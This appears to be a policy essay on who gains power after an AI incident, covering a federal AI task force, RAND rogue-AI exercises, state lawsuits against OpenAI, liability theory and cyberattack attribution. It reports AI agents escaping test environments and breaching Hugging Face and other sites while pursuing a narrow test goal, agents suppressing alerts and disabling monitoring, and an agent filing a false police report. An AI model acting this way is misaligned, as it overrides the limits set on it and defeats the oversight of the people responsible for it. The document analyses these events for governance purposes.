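On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, though other reports describe Clayton as the sole leader. The members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, David Sacks, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic.

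The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

There is little sign that the July intrusion led to the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the announcement to a White House meeting the week before, after which Trump said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. It does not mention Hugging Face. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) also places the announcement after that meeting. The intrusion may have been one reason the executives were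 at the White House, but that is a guess.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy is so far only a modest step towards control by the security agencies. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot order a developer to do anything. Clayton has gained a lead role, but no new legal power or compulsory access to information.

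*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, the task force was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That focus may favour Ferguson's agency over Clayton's, because the FTC can investigate American companies for unfair or deceptive practices and demand their documents. Clayton chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, so Trump could have picked him as much for his experience with companies as for his current office.

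### RAND's "robot insurgency"

The research organisation RAND had already simulated a far worse loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was run four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

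In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

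The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected culprit | What players favoured |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, and moving to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan while asking Beijing for help with its networks. A mistaken finding would therefore have punished the wrong country and driven away a partner the players thought they needed. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive responses.

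Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. For other steps, they wanted a way to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate. Many noted that the experts needed for this mostly work for private companies.

In every run, players wanted to counterattack once they knew an AI was responsible, with options ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This suggests a large role for the military, but Smith and colleagues had cast every player as a national security official, so the exercise cannot show whether such officials would take charge. Players cast as judges and state attorneys general might have issued subpoenas instead.

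RAND has since run many more exercises. Girven, of RAND, reported in 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario about AI and a biological crisis. The resulting proposals included more intelligence and counterintelligence work and better disease surveillance.

A European exercise is a more useful comparison because it put the government itself in an awkward position. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploited a fictional model whose developer had public backing and funding from the state. Players found that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance. A government in that position might find it convenient to blame the criminals or the model instead. In the second half, an open-weight rival with similar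 abilities appeared, and the players lost their leverage over the first developer.

### Do security agencies fill the vacancy?

There is little evidence that security agencies gained the most after July, as they should have if blaming a model leaves no institution in charge and they step in by default. The NSA received its role in reviewing models before the intrusion. It helped write the October guidance on control incidents, but that guidance is voluntary. The Pentagon's proposed programme for tracking AI incidents and the Homeland Security shutdown power are both still in draft legislation.

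OpenAI, the developer, mostly took charge itself. It had the models, records and staff to investigate, and the White House did not want to regulate. Blame soon extended from the model to the company, and by November California was arguing in court that OpenAI had been careless.

This is only one case, and the harm was fairly small, since the agents mostly took answers to a test. If they had shut down nine hospitals for six days, the government could not have left the investigation to the developer. Under the 2016 directive that officials followed after SolarWinds, the FBI would lead the investigation and CISA would help the hospitals, whether or not anyone had directed the agents. If the agents were still spreading, as in RAND's exercise, the NSA and the military would probably become more involved to stop the attack, and they might well do so before anyone knew that a model was to blame.

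## When a developer is blamed for negligence, do courts or regulators gain?

State attorneys general have gained the most so far. Each is a state's chief lawyer, usually elected, who can sue a company and then negotiate a settlement that works much like regulation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, attorneys general told OpenAI to stop its testing and subpoenaed it, and California's attorney general sued it for endangering the public. They relied mainly on laws much older than frontier AI, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

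### Negligence, strict liability and public nuisance

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. If the nine hospitals sued their software supplier over its default password, they would have to prove that a reasonable supplier would have changed it and that changing it would have kept the agents out. Judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable, so negligence cases give courts some influence over how companies work.

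Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Law professor Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. A court would not need to decide which precautions a developer should have taken. Strict liability could therefore cost developers more than negligence would, while giving judges less say over developers' methods.

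A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. Governments bring most of these cases, and they can ask a judge to order the defendant to remove the danger. That makes nuisance the closest of these claims to regulation. Courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay California cities and counties $305 million over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

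### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of lawsuits with safety rules comes from the economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year. Liability makes a company pay after an accident, and regulation tells it what to do beforehand. Shavell compared them on four factors, which apply to frontier AI roughly as follows:

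| Factor | At a frontier AI developer | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows the risk | The developer knows more than any agency, though it cannot fully predict its models | Liability |
| Whether the firm can pay | Probably, after a small accident, but not after a catastrophe | Regulation, for the largest harms |
| Whether anyone would sue | Victims may not notice the intrusion or know whose model was responsible | Regulation |
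| Administrative cost | Courts act only after harm, but a regulator would have few developers to watch | Liability, slightly |

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither method alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better.

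A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause can save money by skipping a worthwhile precaution. For example, a firm worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a risk it could remove by spending $500 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But the firm can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it saves $400 million on average by doing nothing.

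The firm would have to be worth at least $50 billion before the threat of a lawsuit made the precaution worth buying. OpenAI is worth far more than that, since Florida put its valuation at more than $850 billion in June. But much of that valuation is not cash but profits that investors expect in future, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe. Even the full valuation would not cover a harm of several trillion dollars.

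A regulator could simply order the firm to spend the $500 million, provided it knew that the precaution existed and worked.

### Paying for near misses

Nobody can collect damages from a bankrupt developer. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes to solve this problem without relying mainly on a regulator. When an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused far more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

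In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

This example leaves out the chance that no near miss happens. Suppose the $10 billion firm also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first, which the same precaution would prevent. Punitive damages of $5 billion would raise its expected losses from $100 million to $600 million, enough to make the precaution worth buying. But if the chance of a small accident were only 1%, even damages that took everything the firm owned would not make the precaution worth buying.

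Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are rare. In a forum discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also conceded that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He would address this by basing damages on how closely the two risks are linked, but a jury would find that hard to judge.

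Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times as large. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that they would send developers a very noisy signal about how much care to take. Weil answers that regulators must estimate the same risks, and before anything has gone wrong. That is a good reply, although a jury that has just heard about an accident may well exaggerate how close it came to a disaster.

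Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and that court-made law changes too slowly. Weil, in his reply to them, agrees that court-made law is too slow and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. Even under his plan, courts would therefore gain little until legislators acted.

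He would also make developers buy insurance, with the required coverage rising as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor hold enough money of its own could not deploy its model, so an insurance company would in effect decide whether the model was safe enough.

Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout (2025) describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* how some have audited their customers and enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Being insured can also make a company less careful. Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement covering routine accidents would do little good. He prefers a narrow one for catastrophes, with a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring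 itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance business that could benefit from more demand for cover, although it did not fund the research.

According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Compulsory insurance might then work only up to a limit, with the government paying for the rest, as it does in part for terrorism. Payouts would also depend on the wording of the policies, because an insurer may refuse to pay once a government blames a foreign state, as the NotPetya victims discovered.

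### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Neither of his two claims is formally for negligence.

One of California Attorney General Bonta's two claims against OpenAI is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while it broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The other claim is for public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against the company's experiments.

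Deception claims suit a case in which the main victim has decided not to sue. Bonta mainly needs to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, whereas a negligence claim would require him to show that carelessness injured a particular person.

His account of the facts is still mostly about carelessness. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it deliberately removed its models' safeguards before testing them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. His argument that the general risk was foreseeable is strong, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier.

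Bonta also points to other intrusions. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the software code distributor RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the targets. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI and others identified these cases after the Hugging Face attack, so the cases are better evidence of a continuing danger than of what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

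OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This gap may help the deception claim more than the nuisance claim.

California wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance;
- fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation;
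- make OpenAI return money or property that it obtained improperly;
- take any profits that came from the violations.

If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines on both defendants would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

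According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem at every major AI lab, and that it had since created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Showing that rivals have the same problem would not answer a claim of deception, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. Courts can still decide that a whole industry has been careless.

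Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using these admissions against OpenAI is fair, but other developers may respond by publishing less. After the SolarWinds case, security staff similarly feared they would have to write less down.

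### The other states and the nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children, people at risk of suicide and mass shooters whom it allegedly helped. The state claims deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It expressly renounces any federal claim, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

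In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman about Hugging Face. They said OpenAI's failure to ensure safety "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show such testing was safe. A letter cannot compel any of this, but requiring a company to prove an activity is safe before continuing it is what a licensing agency does, and the federal government had disclaimed that role in June. All 15 were Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat.

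Eight states then filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these mostly repeated the kind of claims about children and false safety promises that states had just settled with Meta. The suits also cited the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The attack gave these states more material for a case they probably would have brought anyway.

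On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking an order that would halt further development of frontier AI. They cite executives' own warnings about catastrophe, and incidents such as an AI agent submitting a false report to Philadelphia police. They argue that companies that admit they cannot reliably control their models should not be building stronger ones.

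Ordering a halt would be an extraordinary use of power by one state judge. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits would also have to show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private parties who sue. Even a judge who took the warnings seriously could order something narrower, such as better isolation during tests, or leave the decision about a halt to legislators.

### What regulators can do instead

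In California, the main regulatory enforcer is also the attorney general. Only that office can sue for penalties under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which allows up to $1 million per violation. The law requires developers to report incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and they can be penalised for not following it. This makes a company's own commitments enforceable, though weaker commitments are easier to meet. Attorney General Bonta brought the OpenAI case under the older laws, which let him seek an order against the testing itself.

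New York's RAISE Act will also rely on the state's attorney general for enforcement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, so New York will have something closer to a specialist AI agency.

Federal officials and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. When supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence act, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Bonta Sounds Alarm* (2025), and Congress left the ban out. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The California Attorney General's *Attorney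 General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Bonta and 23 colleagues also opposed a possible override by the federal communications regulator.

A federal override of state AI laws might not protect OpenAI from the November suit. The ban that the Senate rejected would have largely spared general laws that treat AI like other technology, such as laws against deception and nuisance. If Congress overrode SB 53 but left those general laws alone, state legislatures would lose power while attorneys general and judges kept theirs.

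In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after failing to win agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

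The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that it was defective and harmed them, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Only people, not companies, can claim under these rules, so Hugging Face could not have used them even if it had been wholly European. The rules also would not normally cover a research model that its developer never puts on the market. If an AI product shut down European hospitals, an injured patient could sue its maker under the directive, but the hospitals would need another law to recover their costs. European courts gain a useful tool for getting evidence, but the Commission's AI Office has more power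 to act before anybody is hurt.

### Why attorneys general come out ahead

Attorneys general can act as both litigators and regulators. They can investigate a company, sue it, and then settle on terms that govern how it operates for years. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has also been building an AI oversight programme with more in-house expertise. He already had the legal powers, so in practice he gains staff and the leading role.

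OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows how this can produce lasting oversight without a new statute. California law treats a nonprofit's assets as charitable, and the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that the attorney general supervises them. OpenAI needed Attorney General Rob Bonta not to object to its move to a more conventional business structure. In return, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

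The agreement came from charity law and a corporate deal, not from blame for an accident, and it did not prevent the July attack. An internal committee is still part of the company it reviews. Bonta might now ask for an outside monitor with access to OpenAI's tests, which would give California more information than his subpoenas have produced.

Courts may gain little if OpenAI settles on such terms. A settlement normally leaves no ruling on what careful testing requires, so the next victim would have to argue the point from the beginning. If the case goes to trial and the judge orders specific precautions, a San Francisco court would become a kind of safety regulator, probably with an outside expert to check compliance. Florida and the eight October states have their own cases in nine other courts, and each court could order OpenAI to take different precautions.

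## How much does it matter who explains an incident first?

The first explanation of an incident probably has the most influence on what presidents and agencies do in the next few weeks. It should matter less for statutes and court rulings, which usually come after investigators have had time to check it. This is hard to prove because in most famous cyberattacks the first official suspicion turned out to be right, so the account may have lasted because it came first or because it was true.

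### Days from disclosure to finding

Attribution lag is the time between an incident becoming known and a formal finding of who caused it. Times in the table below are measured from the day the public learned of the incident. The suspicion column includes any suspicion an official voiced, even anonymously, so it is less exact than the last column.

| Incident | Public disclosure | First official suspicion | Formal finding |
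| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | About 10 days (unnamed US official) | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 33 days (leaked NSA assessment) | 221 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 4 days (Ukraine's security service) | 233 days |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 5 days (Secretary of State Pompeo) | 23 days for "likely Russian", 123 days for the SVR |
| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021 | 3 days | 3 days |
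| GTG-1002 | 13 November 2025 | None before Anthropic's report | 0 days, by Anthropic only |
| Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | None | 5 days, by OpenAI's admission |

The two slowest findings are the ones several governments backed. WannaCry was malware that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, and the United States took seven months to blame North Korea for it. Forensic work explains only part of these delays. The leaked NSA assessment of WannaCry came six months before the public finding, and the CIA had privately blamed Russia for NotPetya about three months before the White House did. Officials presumably spent much of the remaining time deciding whether to go public and persuading allies to join them.

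The FBI was much faster in the Sony case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* attributes this partly to the studio's reporting the attack within hours.

The zero for GTG-1002 looks better than it should, because Anthropic announced the attack and the culprit together, two months after detecting the campaign. Outsiders had no time to offer a different explanation before Anthropic gave its own. No government appears to have published its own finding since.

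Seven famous cases are a poor sample, since people remember the attacks that somebody solved. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 in its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. Its *Attribution Tracker*, an online tool for attributions made since 2022, shows that most come within four months of an incident's start, though some take 50 months or longer.

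That four-month figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. EuRepoC starts counting when the attack begins, which may be long before anyone notices. By that method, the SolarWinds finding took about 27 months, from the first known intrusion in January 2019 to the naming of the SVR. EuRepoC also counts security companies' reports and criminals' own claims of responsibility, which tend to come sooner than government statements. Incidents that nobody has solved yet are left out of the delay figures, so the typical delay looks shorter than it will turn out to be.

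### Why an early account might last

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. A crisis can bring them together and open a "policy window", during which advocates attach a proposal they already have to the problem getting attention. The window closes when attention moves on, when key officials leave, or when people feel they have dealt with the problem.

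If Kingdon is right, the explanation that matters is the one circulating while the policy window is open, even if a better one arrives later. His theory also implies that people with a draft ready have an advantage. CISA's new powers in the fiscal 2021 defence act fit the point about drafts well, since they were written before the SolarWinds hack was publicly known, but they fit the point about explanations badly, because Congress didn't need an explanation of the hack to pass them.

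Governments can adopt emergency measures much faster than investigators can complete the forensics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force within three days. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks, while the sender of that autumn's anthrax letters was still unknown. TSA issued its first pipeline directive 20 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Other responses were slower. The $650 million for CISA came 88 days after the SolarWinds disclosure, Executive Order 14028 came 150 days after it, and the incident-reporting law that followed Colonial took ten months. An agency using an emergency power will often act before there is a reliable finding, whereas Congress usually acts after one unless it is frightened.

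*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitisation theory, which deals with cases where people are frightened. An official declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and asks to set aside the normal rules because of that threat. The theory calls this declaration a "securitising move", which succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Senator Durbin made such a move when he talked of war after the SolarWinds hack, but it failed.

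The theory gives persuasion a large role, but American law doesn't always require it. The Commerce Department did not have to convince the public, Congress or a judge before sending its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. At least until someone sues, an official with that kind of power needs only a threat that satisfies the statute.

Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum adapted the theory to cyber security in a 2009 article, *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. They pointed out that cyber threats are so technical that experts can present a political judgment as a neutral fact. This should help whoever has the logs, because most of the audience can't tell the forensic findings from the interpretation.

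Early accounts also last because people can keep relying on information after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. For an AI incident, this suggests that clearing one suspect corrects the first account less effectively than naming the real culprit. But the finding may not apply to a national crisis, in which opponents and journalists keep attacking the first account.

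Two real cases suggest different answers. The first is NoName057(16), a group that floods websites with traffic until they fail, which appeared in March 2022. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that analysts and governments at first treated it as a band of pro-Russian volunteers. That account lasted more than three years, until December 2025, when the United States and its partners said that an organisation created on the Kremlin's behalf had set the group up and helped choose its targets.

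The other case is the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, which people initially blamed on Islamic State. Investigators were looking at Russian hackers within about two months. The cases may differ because knocking a national broadcaster off the air gave France a strong reason to investigate, while most of NoName's attacks were individually minor. If so, an early mistake is most likely to go uncorrected when no one has much reason to investigate further.

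Explaining an incident quickly does not by itself seem to bring power. GTG-1002 and Hugging Face had two of the three shortest lags in the table, and no federal agency clearly gained authority from either. TSA did gain authority after the third, Colonial, but millions of drivers had just had trouble finding fuel.

### What the public does with uncertainty

Survey experiments are the best evidence on how people react when the culprit is in doubt. They measure support for retaliation, which may influence politicians, but they don't measure whether an agency gains a power.

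Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans using a discrete-choice design, in which people choose between options whose details the researchers vary. The less certain the attribution was, the less people supported an economic, diplomatic or military response. This drop in support was large when the suspect was a diplomatic ally and smaller when it was a rival, and it also varied with the respondent's political party.

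When evidence was missing, respondents relied on their existing opinions of the suspected country. For a politician who wants to retaliate, a hedged statement that China was "probably" responsible might therefore be nearly as useful as a confident one, while the same hedged statement about France would not help.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) gave people short descriptions of an attack. They varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. The certainty and timing of attribution, which they together called covertness, had the largest effect. Late and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation after both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

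The experiment found no evidence that the scale of the damage affected support for retaliation, which was high throughout. This weakens but doesn't remove the suspicion that institutions gain after foreign attacks only because those attacks do more harm. Other experiments have found that deaths increase support for retaliation, and legislators may react to damage differently from survey respondents. The result on timing fits NotPetya, where modest sanctions followed a late accusation.

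People also have to believe the accusation. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, thought it plausible that politics complicates how Americans judge such claims, and tested this in two survey experiments. Agreement between the parties seems to matter, since Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that support for using force was consistently higher when both parties accepted the attribution.

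In the first few weeks of the SolarWinds incident, President Trump disagreed with his secretary of state about who was responsible. The January finding then contradicted the president (Sebenius, 2021). Kreps and Das's finding suggests that this division would have made it harder for the government to build support for retaliation, however good its evidence was.

In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler argued that authorities should be more open rather than say nothing until they are sure, because a lack of information scares people and what they imagine is much worse than the reality. Schulzke argued in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) that doubt about the attacker also makes it harder for the public to judge its own government's response.

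These findings apply to AI only by analogy, because the experiments centre on attackers and retaliation, and a government would hardly "retaliate" against OpenAI. The finding about rivals probably transfers best. If the hospitals' logs were equally consistent with Chinese intelligence and with an American laboratory's runaway agents, many Americans would presumably suspect China, and an official who blamed China on the first day would meet little resistance.

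### The case for taking longer

Attribution generally gets more reliable with time, Bendiek and Schulze observe in *Attribution* (2021), a study of five cyber operations against European targets. The European Union did not sanction anyone for WannaCry or NotPetya until July 2020, three years after the attacks. One reason for the delay is that people under EU sanctions can challenge them in the European Court of Justice, so the evidence has to hold up in court. Another is that only a few member states can trace attacks well and are willing to share what they find.

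Bendiek and Schulze thought the EU took too long, and three years seems hard to defend. Some of the Russian officers on the 2020 list were already under the same travel bans and asset freezes for something else, so the new sanctions had no effect on them.

The American finding on WannaCry is a better argument for patience. When a reporter asked whether the government had been too slow, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, replied that the important thing was "to do it right and not to do it fast". He said a mistake would have harmed the country more than speed could have helped it. According to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had all seen the American analysis and joined in the accusation.

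Taking time over the attribution led to agreement but few consequences. Bossert conceded that the United States had already used nearly every form of pressure on North Korea. Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security made the clearest institutional claim at the briefing, saying the department planned to go beyond voluntary help and start "intervening directly with companies when necessary". So an agency can use a slow finding, as well as a quick one, to argue for a larger role. Congress did not pass CIRCIA, which includes compulsory reporting, until 2022.

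Waiting longer to attribute an incident does not guarantee that allies will join. Rottinger and colleagues recorded five joint attributions of specific incidents in 2025, none of them for an incident against an EU member state. Germany waited until 2025 to blame Russian military hackers for an August 2024 intrusion at its air traffic control service. Denmark did not join the December advisory on NoName and a related group, but separately blamed both groups nine days later.

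Delay helps courts, inspectors and outside researchers more reliably, because they can do little without records. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack appeared 41 days after the first disclosure and corrected earlier accounts of the attack's scale and motive. The pipeline safety agency proposed its fine against Colonial a year after the attack on the company, long after the public had come to blame DarkSide. In both cases the later work brought attention back to what a company had done.

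This advantage depends on the evidence surviving. A company that controls the logs can lose them, overwrite them or stop answering questions, and it has more opportunities to do so the longer an inquiry takes. State attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, evidently with this risk in mind.

The SolarWinds case suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to publish a hedged finding first and a firm one later. In January, CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021) noted that the FBI was still analysing evidence "to determine further attribution". This hedging did not stop Congress from funding CISA, and it left officials room to correct a mistake, which is much harder after a flat accusation. In April, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named the SVR, and an accompanying advisory gave network defenders technical details.

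### When the developer publishes first

OpenAI was the first to explain who was behind the Hugging Face attack, though not the first to disclose it. Its statement of 21 July, titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test, in pursuit of "a rather narrow testing goal". The statement invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models and ended with Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thanking the company for its collaboration. Delangue also said that Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

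Someone who read only that statement would have pictured software that took its task too far and two companies cooperating sensibly. OpenAI did not mention that its staff had been responding to warning signs for weeks. A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. The first statement's main facts were true, and OpenAI had called them preliminary, but it gained an advantage by choosing which true facts people heard first.

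Explaining the incident first gave an advantage on the question of motive for about five weeks, until METR's review. The advantage on the question of responsibility was brief. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within two days, and California later offered a competing account based on carelessness.

OpenAI may have benefited most from ending speculation about foreign attackers, which also helped the public. If Hugging Face had waited five weeks instead of five days to learn whose agents had attacked it, some official would probably have offered a guess.

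Anthropic had a stronger position with GTG-1002. It chose when to disclose the incident, named the group and accused China. It also controlled the technical evidence, and the accused had no records to publish in reply, so nobody outside the company could easily have produced a competing account.

AI tools will probably make the first account of an incident arrive sooner, because they speed up the analysis done by whoever already has the records. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs, and reported that they did in hours what would usually take days. But faster log analysis would have done little to shorten the six months between the NSA's private assessment of WannaCry and the public finding, or a regulator's wait for a reply to its subpoena.

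A developer's use of AI to read transcripts could widen the gap between its first account and the first independent check. METR also used AI to read OpenAI's transcripts, but it published more than a month after OpenAI's statement, partly because it needed OpenAI's permission and data before it could start. If a law gave outside investigators the same logs on the same day, AI could instead narrow the gap by letting them test the developer's account within the week. We can't tell from a single incident which will happen.

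After the attack on the nine hospitals, the developer's own AI agents might produce a polished timeline by morning that traces the attack entirely to the supplier's default password. The timeline would reach the White House before the FBI had served its first warrant. It could be accurate in every detail and still omit the results of tests where the same agents had locked systems and wiped backups.

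## What did mistaken blame for the 2001 anthrax letters leave behind?

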